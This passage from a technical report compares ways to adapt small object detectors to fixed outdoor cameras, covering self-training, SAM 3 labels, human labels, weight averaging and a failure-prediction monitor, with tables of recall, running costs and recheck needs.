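Gasmi labelled every object of interest in each image because training on partly labelled datasets had made the detector forget classes it already knew. This forgetting probably had the same cause as the problem Justad's detectors had when they trained on their own incomplete boxes.

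Human checks matter more when the objects are unusual. SAM 3 detects people and cars easily, but it did poorly on the specialised Roboflow datasets when given only class names. If SAM 3 labelled yellow caps as hard hats throughout a video, the small detector would learn the mistake, and adding more frames from the same camera would repeat it.

### Using a foundation model to watch for missed people

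*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) presents a monitor that estimates whether a detector has missed someone in an image. The monitor works alongside YOLOv8 large and the original DINO vision model, the predecessor of DINOv2 and DINOv3.

For each image, the monitor takes features from inside YOLOv8 and a summary of the whole image from DINO. A small network combines them and produces two lists of 64 numbers, one for each model. The cosine similarity between the lists is the safety score, and the monitor flags the image if the score is too low.

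Zimmermann and colleagues trained the small network on COCO photographs with labelled people, leaving YOLOv8 and DINO unchanged. They marked an image as unsafe if YOLOv8 had missed at least one person, and safe otherwise. Training made the two lists more similar for safe images and less similar for unsafe ones. They then set the threshold so that the monitor would wrongly flag 5% of safe images, and used that threshold in all the tests.

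| Test images | People found, all images | People found, images that passed the monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COCO | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| COCO-O, bad weather | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| COCO-O, average of all six groups | 29.1% | 34.2% |

Recall rises because the monitor sets aside many of the images in which YOLOv8 missed someone. The detector finds no more people than before, and a person or another system still has to deal with the images set aside.

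The gain is large on familiar photographs but much smaller on unfamiliar ones. On COCO-O, YOLOv8 still missed about two-thirds of the people in images the monitor had passed. The paper claims in its conclusion that recall is 85% on new kinds of image as well, but its results contradict this.

A simpler method, which flags images whose YOLOv8 features differ from those of safe training images, did almost as well on COCO-O, at 32.8%. On ordinary COCO photographs it reached only 65.1%, so the monitor's main advantage is recognizing familiar scenes that are difficult for the detector.

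The bad-weather result is the most relevant to an outdoor camera. The share of people missed in accepted images fell from 34% to 29%. That drop would be useful, but it is far from enough to rely on. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test the monitor on a fixed camera or measure how long it takes per image.

### Running costs and repeat checks

The options differ more in how much work they need before and after installation than in how fast the detector runs. The times below are published figures for graphics processors, not for the chips inside cameras.

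| Option | Labelled site images for training | Time per image | Hardware | What to recheck after a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unadapted YOLO11 nano | none | 2.2 ms | 2.6 million weights | recall and false alarms |
| Unadapted RF-DETR nano | none | 2.3 ms | 30.5 million weights | recall and false alarms |
| Grounding DINO tiny, prompted with text | none | 310 ms | a powerful graphics processor | prompt and confidence threshold |
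| Small detector trained on its own boxes, with tracking | none, but 9,000 unlabelled frames | same as before training | possibly the camera itself, though untested | whether it still beats the unadapted version |
| Small detector trained on SAM 3's labels | none, but 9,000 unlabelled frames | same as before training | a server for labelling | the same, and SAM 3's labels on new frames |
| Small detector trained on human labels | 300 in Gasmi's project | same as before training | a computer for training | whether the labels cover the new conditions |
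| Averaged weights | same as for fine-tuning | same as before training | storage for both versions | the mixing share a |
| Detector with a failure monitor | none, but 64,115 labelled COCO images | not measured | YOLOv8 large and DINO, which adds 86 million weights | missed people and the monitor's alarm rate |

YOLO11 nano and RF-DETR nano look equally fast in published timings, but RF-DETR nano needs almost 12 times as much memory for its weights. RF-DETR nano's published time is also probably for images of 384 by 384 pixels, the size it was designed for. Justad used images of 640 by 640, which have nearly three times as many pixels, so RF-DETR nano would have run more slowly in those tests. Justad's own preliminary timings differed from the published ones, and the thesis recommends measuring speed on the actual device.

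Background subtraction takes more computation at run time because each frame needs two passes through the backbone. In the seasonal test, it also made most of the adapted detectors worse in winter than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Every option still requires some hand-labelled test images. To measure a recall of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, an operator needs roughly 140 independent objects. The operator has to repeat the test in the new conditions, because a loss that appears only in snow won't show up in summer test images. Measuring a very low false-alarm rate takes many more images, as the supermarket example showed.

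This test is more useful if the operator keeps the unadapted detector. If the adapted version does worse in the first snow, as YOLO11 large did, the operator can switch back while preparing a new one. Unlabelled winter frames take almost no effort to collect, and SAM 3 or the tracking method could label them for another round of training. Justad recommends this continual adaptation but had not tried it.

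Operators may also not need to train a separate detector for every camera. Justad proposes training one detector on 80 of the Scenes100 cameras and testing it on the other 20. If it performed nearly as well as detectors adapted to single cameras, an operator could avoid most of the retraining. Having learned from many places, it might also lose less accuracy when one of them changed.
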